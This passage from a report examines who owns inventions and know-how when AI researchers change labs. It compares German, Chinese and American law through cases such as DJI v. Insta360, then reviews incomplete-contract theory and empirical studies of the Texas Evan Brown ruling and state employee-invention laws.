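If a lab does file for a patent, a departing researcher may gain rights that she can use elsewhere. Section 14 requires the employer to release the invention to her for any foreign country where it does not want protection, early enough for her to apply there herself. The lab may keep a non-exclusive right to use the invention in that country if it pays her. If it wants to drop an application or patent before it has fully paid her compensation, it must tell her and transfer the rights if she asks. A German lab that patents a method only in Europe could leave its former employee with the American rights, which her new employer might want to buy.

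### Know-how that nobody can patent

These rules apply only to inventions that could qualify for a patent or a utility model, which excludes much of an AI researcher's know-how. Section 3 calls other technical innovations "technical improvement proposals", and section 20 requires employers to pay for the ones they use if these give them an advantage similar to a patent's. A secret method for filtering training data might meet that test, because rivals cannot see it and so cannot copy it. The act leaves pay for lesser improvements to collective agreements and company-level bargaining.

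The act does not require an employee to report these improvements under section 5 or keep them secret under section 24, and the employer has no duty to file anything. The lab has to protect them through trade secret law and contracts, as it would in other countries. German ownership law imposes a firm duty of secrecy for a few well-defined inventions but almost none for the know-how that makes an experienced researcher valuable to a rival.

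Section 24 also does not cover the result of the risk trial, because the result is not an invention. But if she could not explain the trial without describing the unreleased training method, section 24 would cover that part of what she said.

### China's one-year rule

In China, an invention is a service invention and belongs to the former employer if the employee made it within a year of leaving and it relates to her duties or assigned tasks in the old job. Li (2026), in *Whose work is it, really?*, places this rule in Article 13 of the Patent Law's implementing regulations, whose current version took effect on 20 January 2024. Older cases cite it as Article 12.

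The rule is meant to cover a researcher who leaves mid-project and finishes the work a few months later for someone else. It does not stop anyone from joining a rival. Chinese law applies a similar rule to technical work that nobody has patented. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *Dispute cases over ownership of patent rights (patent application rights)* explains that the Civil Code has a broader category of technical achievements, which includes software. Under a judicial interpretation, an employee who continues related development work within a year of leaving counts as still performing her old employer's tasks, unless other laws provide otherwise. Courts also consider any agreement between the employer and employee about such work.

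Most disputes turn on whether the new invention "relates to" the old job. The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, set out how to decide this in Shenzhen Weibond Technology v. Li Jianyi, which it later designated as a guiding case for lower courts. Judges have to balance the interests of the employee and both employers and, according to WIPO, consider four factors:

- what the employee's duties and assigned tasks actually were;
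- what the patent covers and how it relates to those duties;
- whether the former employer did related research or had another legitimate source for the technology;
- whether the patent holder or inventor can reasonably explain how they developed the technology or where they got it.

Li Jianyi had worked in production and manufacturing at Weibond. Three months after leaving, he applied for a patent on a medical dispensing device, which he later transferred to a company he controlled. He argued that he had developed the device from public material and had played no real part in Weibond's research. But Weibond had technical drawings and research purchase forms he had signed, and records of him taking part in engineering discussions. The Shenzhen and Guangdong courts ruled against him, and the Supreme People's Court refused to reopen the case.

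A 2022 dispute between the vehicle maker CFMoto and Segway had the opposite outcome. A CFMoto engineer responsible for developing whole vehicles had moved to a new employer, which obtained a patent on an air filter. CFMoto argued that air filters belonged to the same technical field as vehicle development. The court held that it could not extend the field of one specific component to vehicles in general.

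In an earlier case, the court also looked at the employee's specific duties. Lifang & Partners' *Test of Post Employment Service Inventions* (2016), by a lawyer who handled the case, describes an engineer who had managed and maintained projects for the Chinese subsidiary of an American environmental company. In his first year at a competitor, he made several inventions that the competitor patented. The court rejected the old employer's claim because it had not proved that the inventions fell within his duties. The court also held that the test for whether an invention belongs to the employer should be no looser for inventions made after leaving than for those made on the job.

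In all three cases the court relied on what the employee had worked on rather than on job titles. That may favour AI labs, because a researcher's code changes, experiment logs and messages record her work in far more detail than the signed drawings did in Weibond. The same records could help her if they show that she never worked on the subject of the new patent.

### DJI v. Insta360

A current case is testing the rule on a larger scale. DJI, the leading maker of consumer drones, and Insta360, a camera company that entered the drone market in 2025, are both based in Shenzhen. On 23 March 2026, DJI sued in the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, claiming ownership of six Insta360 patents on flight control, structural design and image processing. DJI says its former engineers made the inventions within a year of leaving. According to Li, it was DJI's first patent ownership suit in China.

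Insta360 accepts that the employees joined it within that year, according to the Tencent News article *美国官司只打了18天，大疆影石把战场搬回了深圳* (叶, 2026). It argues that the inventions are its own independent work and that the patents are not central to its business. Its founder, Liu Jingkang, said he had personally come up with one of the disputed ideas, a one-button manoeuvre in which a drone dives down the side of a building. A DJI representative replied that the legal test is whether an invention relates to the work at the former employer, not who first had the idea.

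DJI's answer is correct but incomplete. The rule covers inventions that former employees make. If Liu devised the manoeuvre and the former DJI engineers contributed nothing inventive, DJI would have no employee's invention to claim. If the engineers worked out how to perform it in flight, Insta360 could lose the patent even if the original idea was Liu's. Insta360's development records will matter a great deal, because the fourth Weibond factor concerns how the inventors arrived at the technology.

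The six patents cover different technologies, so the engineers' old duties may match some better than others. Wei Xiaobin, a lawyer whom 叶 interviewed, expects the court to examine each patent separately and thinks it could divide them between the companies. The court postponed a hearing planned for 3 April after both sides raised new procedural matters, and rescheduled one of the cases for 27 July. By 29 July 2026, it had not ruled on the merits.

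### Why companies sue over ownership

To win a trade secret case, DJI would have to identify its secrets, show that it had taken reasonable steps to protect them, and prove that Insta360 had wrongfully obtained or used them. Insta360 would hold much of the evidence. For an ownership claim, DJI has to prove when the engineers left, what they had worked on and how the patents relate to that work. It already has the personnel and project records, and Insta360's patents are public. DJI does not have to show that anyone copied or took anything.

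Eunice Yan, a Shenzhen lawyer quoted by Li, says a link between the employee's departure date and the technology is enough to create a presumption in the former employer's favour, but the claim is harder to prove than this suggests. Weibond had to produce documents showing what Li Jianyi had done, and the former employer in the Lifang & Partners case lost because it could not prove the connection. The claim is still much easier to prove than the theft of a secret.

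The winner also gets the patents, and could then stop the other company from using the inventions. Yan says trade secret cases, by contrast, usually end in injunctions or damages. But according to WIPO, the Supreme People's Court held in Tianjin Greenpine v. Huabei Pharmaceutical that the owner of a technical secret has rights to a patent if the secret forms the patent's substantial content.

A former employer has to notice an invention before it can claim it. Yongwen Wang, another Shenzhen lawyer, advises companies to watch for patents that their former inventors file in the year after leaving. A hiring company can make this harder by asking the Chinese patent office not to publish an inventor's name. Insta360 did so in at least two of the disputed Chinese filings. The names appeared in its matching applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets companies seek protection in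 many countries through one filing but does not let them withhold inventors' names. DJI says the unnamed inventors were engineers from its drone division.

Liu said that Insta360 withholds inventors' names to stop headhunters from finding its staff, including on patents with no connection to former DJI employees. That reason is plausible, but withholding names would also delay a former employer's claim. It gives little protection once a case starts, because the patent office still has the names and a court can obtain them from the office or order the company to provide them.

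### American clauses on later inventions

In the United States, an employer can claim inventions made after someone leaves only through a contract. The same kind of contract also transfers trade secrets. Graves (2018), in *Is the Copyright Act Inconsistent with the Law of Employee Invention Assignment*, points out that an invention exists as a trade secret before anyone decides whether to patent it. An assignment clause that takes effect immediately can therefore give the employer the secret before any patent application, and the employer may never file one.

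Some contracts extend the assignment past the end of the job, often by six months or a year. Lawyers call this a holdover or trailer clause. The best-known case is Ingersoll-Rand v. Ciavatta, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 1988. Armand Ciavatta, an engineer, had agreed to assign inventions he conceived within a year of leaving if they resulted from his work at Ingersoll-Rand. After the company fired him in 1979, he thought of a new device for supporting mine roofs, a type of product that Ingersoll-Rand also made.

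The court ruled that holdover clauses are enforceable if they are reasonable, but that enforcing this one against Ciavatta would be unreasonable because he had not used confidential information and the existing technology was widely known. It also accepted that an employer's legitimate interest may extend beyond trade secrets to highly specialised, current knowledge that an employee gained only through the employer's research environment. An AI lab could make a strong argument on that basis, since much of what its researchers know is recent, specialised and unknown outside a few companies.

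California courts are far less receptive, because the state bans most contracts that restrain people from working in their field. In 2009 a federal judge in California voided a clause in the employment contracts of Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment. The clause presumed that if a former employee disclosed or applied to patent a related invention within a year of leaving, he had made it while still employed. The judge objected partly because the clause was not limited to inventions based on confidential information. In Whitewater West v. Alleshouse (2020), the Federal Circuit struck down a clause that claimed inventions even if they merely resulted from, or were suggested by, an employee's earlier work on water rides.

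The Applied Materials clause closely resembles the Chinese rule, which gives employers such protection by law. In California, an employer could not get it even if the employee signed an agreement.

### The researcher's first patent at the new lab

Suppose, five months after joining the rival, the researcher invents a new way of ordering training data so that a model learns as much from fewer examples. The rival applies for a patent. The method is different from the one she invented at her old lab, but her job there, too, was to make training cheaper.

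If she works in China, the old lab has a strong claim because the invention falls within the year and relates directly to her former duties, and the old lab did research of the same kind. The rival's best defence would be dated records showing that the idea came from its own experiments. Showing that the method is also part of her new job would not be enough. 叶 reports a Supreme People's Court decision that a link to the new employer's work does not automatically give that employer rights.

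The rival might keep a share. WIPO says that when an employee carries out an old employer's task using a new employer's resources, the two companies own the result according to their contributions, unless they have agreed otherwise. Training experiments need a lot of computing power, so the rival's contribution could be large. If she had instead invented a way to compress finished models for use on phones, CFMoto would help her, because "making AI cheaper" is probably too broad a description of her old duties.

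In Germany, the old lab has no claim to an invention she makes after leaving, however similar it is to her earlier work. The data-ordering method is a service invention of her new employer, though the old lab could still claim it if she had completed it before leaving and failed to report it. Secrecy is the harder problem. If the old lab has kept her earlier training method secret and the new method builds on it, she may not describe the earlier method in the rival's application. The rival also has to apply for a patent or justify secrecy under section 17, so the old lab has a reasonable chance of seeing what she invented.

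A Californian lab would probably lose a claim based on a holdover clause. It could still sue if the researcher had conceived the method before leaving or had used the lab's trade secrets. An early idea that she developed into an invention only at the new lab might not be enough to support a claim. In Bio-Rad v. International Trade Commission (2021), the Federal Circuit held that an assignment clause covering what employees created on the job did not apply to an invention they conceived later, even if it drew on ideas from that job. In New Jersey, the old lab could ask a court to enforce a reasonable holdover clause, and the law there is less predictable.

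China's rule is the most likely of these to affect how a rival uses a new recruit. Wang warns companies to be careful about naming a recruit as an inventor during her first year. A hiring lab could give her work unrelated to her old duties, but that would waste much of the expertise it hired her for. Delaying the patent application until the year ends would not remove the risk, because ownership depends on when she made the invention, though the delay might make that date harder to prove.

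The new lab could most simply keep the method secret, as AI labs often do anyway. The old lab might still have a legal claim, but no published patent would alert it. The one-year rule is therefore likely to affect AI labs less than drone makers, whose rivals can study their products and patents. But the rule does give an undecided lab a reason not to publish a recruit's first discovery.

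## What economic theory predicts

When a lab hires a researcher, neither side can describe the training method she will invent two years later, so the employment contract cannot set a price for it. Economists call such a contract incomplete, and they have used the idea to explain why ownership of an invention matters even though the lab and the researcher can bargain over it afterwards.

### The incomplete-contract argument

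The argument runs in five steps:

1. Nobody can describe an invention before it exists, so the hiring contract cannot say what the researcher will receive for it.
2. Once the invention exists, she and the lab both know roughly what it is worth, but neither could prove the figure in court. A promise to pay her a fair share would be hard to enforce.
3. By then the lab has spent money, and she has spent effort, that they cannot get back.
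4. They have to bargain, and each side's share depends on what it would have if the talks failed. Ownership strengthens a side's position because the owner can use or sell the invention without the other's permission.
5. Both sides see this coming, so whoever expects to do badly in the bargaining puts in less at the start.

Economists call it hold-up when someone exploits a strong position to demand a larger share of the gains after money or effort has been sunk. A researcher can threaten to take what she knows to a rival, and a lab can take her finished idea and pay her nothing extra. In *The Management of Innovation*, Aghion and Tirole (1994) applied this reasoning to research and used it to explain common contract terms such as shop rights and claims on inventions made after an employee leaves.

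In *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) himself raises an objection to the first step. A lab and a researcher who cannot yet describe an invention may still foresee that it could be worth 10. They could agree today that the researcher will describe whatever she finds, that the lab may buy it for 8 or refuse it, and that no other deal between them will be valid. She would then have a strong incentive to find something useful, even though nobody could describe it in advance.

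This contract fails if the two can renegotiate. The lab could refuse the invention, pretend it was useless, and then offer her half its value in a new deal, which she would accept because she would otherwise get nothing. Courts rarely stop two willing parties from trading, so the ban on later deals is hard to make credible. Tirole shows that, once renegotiation is possible, no contract in this simple model can promise the researcher more than the half she could get just by owning the invention.

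### An example with equal splitting

Suppose the researcher has an idea that will cost the lab 4 to develop. The result will be worth 10 at the lab and 7 at a rival. The lab and the researcher bargain after the lab has spent the money, and they split equally the gain from making a deal instead of parting.

If the researcher owns the idea, she can take it to the rival and collect 7. Staying adds only 3, which she and the lab split equally, so she gets 8.5 and the lab gets 1.5. The lab would lose 2.5 on the project and will not fund it, even though the idea is worth 10 and costs 4.

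If the lab owns the idea, it still needs her to finish the work. If she can use none of the idea elsewhere, neither side gets anything without a deal, so they split the 10 equally and the lab makes a profit of 1. But suppose the knowledge in her head is worth 60% of what the whole idea is worth to the rival. She could then get 4.2 by leaving, so a deal would add 5.8 and the lab would keep half of that, 2.9. That is less than the project's cost of 4, so the lab would not fund it in this case either.

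More generally, if a share *s* of the rival's value is portable, the researcher can get 7*s* by leaving and the lab keeps (10 − 7*s*)/2. The lab needs at least 4, so 10 − 7*s* must be at least 8, and *s* can be at most 2/7, or about 29%. Above that, employer ownership no longer makes the project worth funding.

By the same formula, owning the idea raises the lab's share by 3.5 × (1 − *s*), where *s* is the portable share. The increase is 3.5 when nothing is portable, 1.4 when 60% is, and zero when everything is. The portable share depends on how much the researcher remembers and on what trade secret law, her NDA and any non-compete clause let her do with it, so these can determine how much the ownership rule matters.

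The 2/7 threshold depends heavily on how the two sides bargain. Tirole uses a different rule when an inventor has competing buyers. An outside offer affects the deal only if it beats the equal split, and the inventor then gets what the outsider would pay. Under this rule, a researcher who already expects 5 cannot credibly threaten to leave for 4.2, and the threshold rises to 6/7.

| Owner | Portable share | What she can get by leaving | Lab keeps, splitting the gain from a deal | Lab keeps, if only a better offer counts |
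|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | All | 7 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Lab | None | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Lab | 2/7 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Lab | 60% | 4.2 | 2.9 | 5 |
| Lab | 6/7 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The first rule suits a researcher who could earn money from the idea elsewhere while the talks continue, and the second suits one whose resignation would end the talks. Most job offers probably resemble the second case, so 2/7 may exaggerate how easy it is for portable knowledge to defeat employer ownership. Under both rules, the lab refuses to fund an idea that the researcher owns outright.

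### When the lab has the stronger hand

The example leaves out the researcher's effort. In Tirole's simplified version of the Aghion–Tirole model, the researcher chooses how hard to work, and working harder raises the chance of success. She would choose the level of effort that is best for the two sides together if she received the full 10. If she owns the invention, she expects a licence fee of 5, so she works less. If the lab owns it and can use it without her, she gets nothing extra and does only the minimum. Tirole notes that the minimum could include whatever she would do anyway out of curiosity, ego or concern for her career.

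A lab may insist on owning an invention even when the lab and the researcher would together be better off if she owned it. Suppose the invention would be worth 10, and she has a 15% chance of success as an employee and a 25% chance as an owner. The lab would rather have the full value at a 15% chance, worth 1.5 on average, than half the value at a 25% chance, worth 1.25. She would gain more from ownership than the 0.25 the lab would lose, provided the extra effort is not too burdensome, but she may not have the money to buy ownership from the lab.

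According to the summary in *Organizational design of R&D activities* (Ambec and Poitevin, 1998), the best arrangement in the full model depends on whether extra effort from the researcher or extra money from the firm does more for the project, who has the bargaining power at the start, and how much cash the firm has.

An employer can also hold up staff by making them less visible to other firms. Armstrong, Glaeser and Park (2020), in *Intellectual Property Rights, Holdup, and the Incentives for Innovation Disclosure*, point out that a company can delay publishing an employee's success so that rivals don't learn how good she is. This tactic would work better against a junior researcher than a famous one, whose record is already public.

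### Selling an idea without giving it away

So far, both sides have known what the idea is worth, but often the researcher has an idea the lab has not seen and must decide whether to mention it. Arrow (1962) pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that a buyer cannot judge what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for free. A patent solves this problem because the seller can reveal the idea and still stop the buyer from using it. A researcher with an unpatented trick for training models has no such protection.

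An inventor with no legal rights to her idea may still be paid for it. In *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge*, Anton and Yao (2005) review their earlier model, in which such an inventor tells one firm her idea. The firm could use it without paying, but she could then tell a competitor. If the idea earns 10 for a firm that has it alone and 3 for each of two firms that share it, a second firm would pay her up to about 3, so the first has to offer her roughly that much to keep quiet. She could also show the idea's value by disclosing only part of it, but in the model of partial disclosure she does well only if she can put up her own money, which she loses if the rest disappoints.

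A researcher who owns her idea can bargain with her lab by threatening to tell a competitor. That threat is much weaker if the lab owns the idea, because telling a competitor could then be theft of a trade secret. Once she has told the lab her idea, she has little left to bargain with. She could instead say nothing and leave.

In *Start-ups, Spin-offs, and Internal Projects*, Anton and Yao (1995) analyse whether an employee reveals an invention to her employer or leaves to develop it herself, when the invention needs little money to develop and has weak legal protection or none. She sometimes leaves to start a company even though she and her employer would have earned more together. In *Policy Implications of Weak Patent Rights*, Anton, Greene and Yao (2006) explain why it is profitable to leave without revealing the idea. If she reveals it first, her former employer knows what to build and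 can compete with her.

An established firm should be able to outbid the investors who back an employee's start-up. *Why Start-ups?* (Bankman and Gilson, 1999) gives an example in which an investment of 100 is worth 135 after tax inside a profitable company but only 95 in a start-up, which has no other income against which to deduct early losses. The firm probably also knows more than the investors about the employee and the technology. But if it offered large rewards for ideas, staff would start to stake out personal claims to their work in order to sell it. The firm therefore bids too little to keep everyone, and the employees who most want to run their own company leave.

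### Predictions for leaving, secrecy and the spread of methods

If both sides know what an idea is worth and can bargain freely, ownership affects only the researcher's pay, not where she works. In the example, once the lab has spent the 4, she stays no matter who owns the idea, because it is worth 10 at the lab and 7 at the rival. This is a case of the Coase theorem, under which people who can bargain without cost will put a right to its most valuable use, no matter who holds it first.

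Ownership therefore affects departures only when something prevents a deal. One obstacle is that the lab may know better than the researcher what her idea is worth. Tirole notes that haggling can then delay or prevent a sale if she owns the idea. The lab doesn't need to bargain for an idea it already owns.

*When do employees become entrepreneurs?* (Hellmann, 2003) models employees who are not hired to invent but have ideas outside their assigned work. In the model, a firm that owns these ideas refuses to develop them so that employees concentrate on their jobs, and nobody explores anything new. If employees own their ideas and can easily raise money, some explore and leave. If raising money becomes easier still, the firm offers to develop the ideas itself.

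If researchers own their ideas, more of them should leave with ideas the lab knows about, and more start-ups should follow. If the employer owns the ideas, fewer researchers should leave this way, but more may leave with ideas they never disclosed. Anton and colleagues argue that stronger employer rights reduce what a researcher can expect to gain from revealing an idea, which gives her more reason to hide it. The net effect depends on whether the lab could later prove that she had the idea before she left. Germany weakens the incentive to hide ideas by requiring employees to report them and giving employees a right to compensation.

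A low rate of departures does not prove that hold-up is rare, because the threat of departure may also keep projects from being funded. Anand and Galetovic (2000), in *Weak Property Rights and Holdup in R&D*, study a researcher who carries a project's knowledge in her head and may leave the backer who paid for it. In the 1998 working-paper version, they find that when rights over knowledge are weak, no researcher leaves but some projects never get funding. The backer foresees the threat and presumably either pays enough to remove it or declines to fund the project.

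If employees own their inventions, a lab has reason to hide its methods from its staff and to delay announcing their successes. If the lab owns the inventions, staff have more reason to hide ideas from the lab. *The Assignment of Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Armstrong, Glaeser and colleagues, 2025) predicts that stronger employer rights lead to earlier disclosure, because publishing an invention then does less to help its inventor bargain or leave. The next section describes the paper's test of this prediction on patents. The prediction is doubtful for training methods that a lab never patents, because publishing those methods gives them to every rival, whoever owns them.

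Secrecy inside a lab could also reduce the number of people who learn about dangers. If a lab lets each researcher see only her own part of the work because researchers might leave, fewer of them will see the records of safety tests.

The effect of ownership rules on how methods spread is the hardest to predict. Arrow observed that people spread information when they change jobs, and that information is hard to own, which helps everyone use what already exists. But this also weakens the incentive to produce more. A lab that fears hold-up may choose projects that are useless elsewhere, which would lower the rival's 7 in the example. Armstrong and colleagues expect employers with stronger rights to fund more widely useful work. An employee-vesting rule could therefore help existing methods spread, while an employer-vesting rule could lead to more methods worth copying.

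### Do the premises fit AI labs?

The economic models assume that one person can take an idea's value with them when they leave, which is true of only some AI work. A researcher can remember that a certain order of training data works better and explain it to new colleagues in a few minutes. She cannot memorise billions of weights, and she could rewrite a large codebase only slowly. The share of value she can take is therefore high for a training method and close to zero for a finished model. Trade secret law may forbid her to use what she remembers, and this reduces the share more when courts are better at telling a secret from general skill.

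A method for training large models is also of little use without a great deal of computing power. The start-up in the Anton–Yao model needs little money, so it is a poor description of a researcher who wants to train a frontier model. Her more realistic threat is to join a well-funded rival that already has the computers. The need for computers also increases what the lab stands to lose if she leaves, but by less than the cost of the hardware, because the lab can use its machines for something else and loses only what it spent on her experiments.

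Very high pay also undermines the effort model's assumption that the researcher has no money. Without money, she cannot buy the ownership that would motivate her or compensate the lab for the risk that she will leave. A highly paid AI researcher can do both by accepting a lower salary. In the example, a pay cut of 2.5 would be enough for the lab to break even on an idea that she owned. But if the project might fail, she would be giving up guaranteed pay for an uncertain reward, which some researchers would not want to do.

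High pay is also weak evidence of hold-up. Nolan reported that departing Google DeepMind staff cited cash offers. Rivals might make such offers because of what a person knows about her old lab or because few people are as skilled. If skill is the reason, her pay should be high under either ownership rule.

Teamwork can protect a lab's methods but weaken its bargaining position. If ten people each understand one part of a method, one who leaves can take little to a rival. But if two researchers each hold a part that the lab cannot replace, the lab has to bargain with both. Splitting the payoff of 10 three ways leaves the lab with 3.3, so it won't fund the project even though it owns the idea and nothing is portable. Tirole makes a similar point about assets divided among several owners. A rival can also restore portability by hiring the whole team at once.

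Teamwork also weakens the incentive argument for employee ownership. A lone inventor who owns her invention expects half its value, while one of ten co-inventors might expect a twentieth and would have less reason to work harder. Personal claims to ideas would be especially damaging in a team, since people who hope to sell their own part have reason not to explain it to colleagues.

### The case for each rule

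The case for employee ownership is strongest for ideas that depend mainly on a researcher's own initiative. A lab can't order her to have an unexpected idea, and she has little reason to pursue or mention one if the lab will own it without paying her. *Does Strengthening the Property Rights of Employee Inventors Spur Innovation?* (Alok and Subramanian, 2022) argues that stronger rights for employees encourage innovation where firms could otherwise demand better terms once employees have done the work. Employee ownership also lets people develop ideas that their employer chooses not to pursue, which matters if a few large labs concentrate on the same approach.

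The case for employer ownership is stronger when a project needs a lot of the lab's money, many contributors and equipment that no employee could buy. The lab can then combine everyone's work without negotiating a licence with each of them. Most of the work of training a large model is like this, and employee ownership could stop such a project before it starts. Hellmann finds that neither rule is clearly better overall, because employee ownership encourages new ideas while employer ownership protects the existing business.

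Tirole suggests dividing ownership by type of invention, with each type going to the side that does more to create its value. British and Californian law already draw lines of roughly this kind. The theory would favour giving an AI lab a narrower claim than California allows, at least over weekend projects that use none of the lab's computers or secrets, because the lab has no investment in them to protect.

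A lab can also own an invention and give its inventor a share of its value. If she received 3 of the 10 as a reward, she would have some reason to work harder and to report what she found. But, as in the second step of the argument, somebody has to establish what the invention is worth. This is hard even for a patented product with its own sales. It is harder for a secret training method, because the method is one of many things that make a model better and the lab holds all the records.

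## What happened when ownership rules changed

Economic theory predicts that fewer researchers will leave when the employer owns their inventions. To estimate the size of this effect, economists have studied rule changes made by courts and legislatures: a Texas ruling that favoured employers, a group of American state laws that favoured employees, and reforms in Norway and Germany that gave universities ownership of their staff's inventions.

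### Evan Brown's idea

Evan Brown was a programmer at DSC Communications, a Texas telecommunications company. For about twenty years he had worked on a way to translate old mainframe programs into modern computer languages. Salon (2004) reported that he worked out the last part while on holiday in 1996 and wrote to tell his supervisor. He hoped DSC would let him develop the idea while he kept his job. DSC offered him up to $2 million for the rights, but the talks failed. The company fired him and sued him for the idea in 1997. The French company Alcatel bought DSC the next year and continued the case.

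Brown's contract gave DSC any invention he conceived or developed while he worked there, unless he had disclosed it when he was hired, and he had not disclosed this one. He argued that an unfinished idea in his head was not an invention, and that he had worked on it entirely in his own time. In 2002 a Texas district court ruled for Alcatel without a jury trial, and in 2004 the state appeals court upheld that ruling. Brown had to give up the idea and owed $332,000 for Alcatel's legal fees.

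Marc Greenberg, a law professor whom Salon interviewed, thought Brown should have been more guarded or resigned. If Brown had left and spent the next 18 months on the idea, DSC would have struggled to prove that he had developed it on company time. Anton and Yao's model predicts that some employees whose ideas have weak legal protection will leave to develop them.

The ruling works as a natural experiment only if it changed what employers and inventors expected, and it may not have. James Lai, a lawyer who had criticised the decision in a law journal, told Salon that no court had previously enforced such an agreement over something that did not yet exist, but Greenberg did not think the case unusual enough to change employment contracts much. Neither Texas court gave a written opinion on Brown's argument about his own time, the issue that matters most to someone with a weekend project. The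 decision also binds only Texas courts, and judges in other states can follow or ignore it.

*The Legal Environment of Side Project Ownership and IT Innovation* (Wu, Pang and Ren, 2024) surveyed 104 IT workers about the case through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Of these, 58% said they had heard of it, and 65% said they would work on more side projects in a state that protected their ownership. The survey took place long after the ruling, so it is weak evidence of what inventors knew in 2005. Employers' lawyers, who write the contracts, probably noticed the ruling sooner.

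### Inventors before and after the ruling

By 2004, nine states had laws protecting some inventions that staff make in their own time: California (Labor Code section 2870), Delaware, Illinois, Kansas, Minnesota, Nevada, North Carolina, Utah and Washington. A Texas ruling that year, which enforced a sweeping contract, should have changed little in those states, so Armstrong and colleagues compared inventors there with inventors in the rest of the country before and after the decision. They left out Texas in case lobbying or local politics had influenced the courts, but the results were similar when they included it.

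Their data come from successful US patent applications filed from 2003 to 2006. Each inventor on each patent has a separate record, which gives 389,451 records for 183,343 inventors and 171,009 patents. They counted 2003 and 2004 as before the ruling and 2005 and 2006 as after. They mainly compared people who worked for the same company in the same year but lived in different states, so a good or bad year for the company cannot explain the differences. They also adjusted for each inventor's usual behaviour and city, and for yearly trends in each field of technology.

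| Outcome | Average | Estimated effect of the ruling | Change relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor keeps the patent herself | 6.8% | −0.016 points | −0.23% |
| Inventor files a patent for a new employer within a year | 8.8% | −1.9 points | −21% |
| Inventor changes employer within five years (2004 only) | 22.8% | −3.7 points | −16% |
| Inventor moves to a protective state within five years (2004 only) | 2.3% | +4.5 points | +193% |
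| Breadth of the patents that a patent cites | 51.1 | +1.4 | +3% |
| Spread of the later patents that cite it | 32.7 | +1.7 | +5% |

Breadth and spread are scores from 0 to 100. If one company owns all the later patents that cite an invention, the invention's spread is 0. If the citations come equally from four companies, its spread is 75. Breadth uses the same calculation for the earlier patents that the invention cites.

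If the estimate for job changes is right, about 19 of every 100 inventors would change employers within five years under stronger employer rights, instead of about 23. Armstrong and colleagues interpret the results, including the wider usefulness of the patents, as evidence that hold-up fell. They also found that companies became more willing to hire in states where the number of inventors was growing, despite the risk that rivals would poach staff there. But they measured that growth from one year to the next, which is a poor guide to places such as Silicon Valley that have many inventors even in years when the number doesn't rise.

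### How well the results hold up

The 16% fall in job changes is the result most relevant to AI labs, but it has a weaker design than most of the others. The researchers followed each inventor for five years, so someone who patented in 2003 could have moved before or after the ruling. To avoid this overlap, they used only people who patented in 2004, which left no earlier group for comparison. The result shows that inventors in the affected states changed employers less often than colleagues at the same company in protective states, but not that the gap appeared after the ruling.

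There is good reason to think the gap already existed. The protective states include California, where courts refuse to enforce non-compete clauses and an engineer can often join a rival without moving house. Many of the other states enforced such clauses in 2004. Comparing colleagues within one company does not remove differences between their local job markets. Repeating the test without California, or on inventors from the late 1990s, would help to separate the two explanations. Until someone does this, the 16% is better treated as a difference between two groups of states than as the effect of an ownership rule.

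The 193% figure for relocation probably reflects where inventors already lived more than what they thought of the ruling. Roughly half of them lived in affected states, so a gap of 4.5 points around an average of 2.3% implies that almost nobody in the protective states counted as moving to one, as expected, since they were already there. Some legislators do believe that such laws attract workers. New York's senate made this point when the state passed its own law in 2023, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Redefines the Permissible Scope of Invention Assignment Provisions*.

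The estimated 21% fall in patents filed for a new employer comes from a better design, because it compares the same inventors before and after the ruling. But it is sensitive to the date chosen as the start of the new regime. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the test using 8 October 2004, when the Texas Supreme Court declined to hear Brown's case. This moved less than three months of patents from one group to the other, and neither the fall nor the 5% rise in spread was still statistically significant. The researchers suggest that news of the final decision may have travelled slowly, but a result that depends on so few months could also be a chance finding. The 3% rise in breadth held up with the later date, but it concerns what inventors read and cite, not whether they leave.

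Inventors kept fewer patents for themselves after the ruling, as expected if it took ideas away from them, but the fall was tiny and only marginally significant, at about 17 of the roughly 105,000 records that the ruling affected. The method may hide some of the effect, because the comparison was mostly between people at the same company, and a patent that an inventor keeps has no company's name on it. But employees had few such patents to lose. Inventors kept about 13% of the patents in the sample, and only 17% of those dated from a period when the inventor was clearly working for a single company, so employees patenting on their own account made up about 2% of the total.

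The finding on earlier disclosure rests on even fewer cases. During these years, applicants could pay $300 to have the US patent office publish an application before the usual 18 months. Only 511 of the 171,009 patents involved such a request. When the researchers compared each inventor with herself over time, they found that the ruling made no clear difference to how often companies asked. After the ruling, companies that did ask did so about 4% sooner, though at least half of all requests were already made on the filing date. Requesting early publication of a patent application is also unlike a lab's decision to publish the result of a risk trial.

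The size of the main result has also changed between versions, though its direction has stayed the same as the sample grew. *What Happened After a Court Ruled That Employers “Own Your Brain”* (Blumberg, 2025) described a version that used about 82,000 patents from public companies. In that version, affected inventors were 24% less likely to leave for a competitor, and those who moved to another state were 49% more likely to choose a protective one. A draft by Armstrong, Glaeser and colleagues also reported that affected inventors who left were relatively more likely to take jobs outside companies.

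The company-level results add little. Companies with more inventors in affected states in 2003 did more of their patenting there after the ruling, but they would have done so even without it unless they had moved their staff.

### State laws that favoured employees

The protective laws provide an earlier experiment in the opposite direction. Wu and colleagues list Minnesota as the first state to pass one, in 1977, followed by California and Washington in 1979. North Carolina, Illinois, Delaware, Kansas and Utah had joined them by 1989. Alok and Subramanian compared each of seven states that passed such laws with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states chosen to closely match that state's past patenting.

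After the laws passed, the number of patents rose by 14%, and their quality rose by several measures, including later citations. The increase covered companies with and without earlier patents, and both inventions useful mainly to one company and inventions with wider uses. In an earlier version of the paper, Alok and Subramanian reported that first-time patenting by new private companies rose by 17.8% and that patents on company-specific inventions by established companies rose by 13.8%. They argue that an employee's work on her own open-ended ideas and her work on the employer's projects reinforce each other.

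Patents from universities, and patents that inventors had not assigned to anyone, did not change. The researchers treat this as a check that the laws, not a general boom, caused the increase, since the laws should not have affected universities or independent inventors. But employees who gain the right to their weekend inventions might be expected to patent them in their own names. In both this study and the Texas one, patents kept by individuals barely changed, and the changes were in companies' patents. Some of the extra patents may come from employees who started companies and assigned their inventions to them.

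States do not pass laws at random, so the 14% figure is limited evidence of the laws' effect. California and Washington had fast-growing technology industries in the 1980s, and patenting there would probably have risen without a new law. A synthetic control is matched to a state's trends before the law, so it cannot account for a boom that begins afterward.

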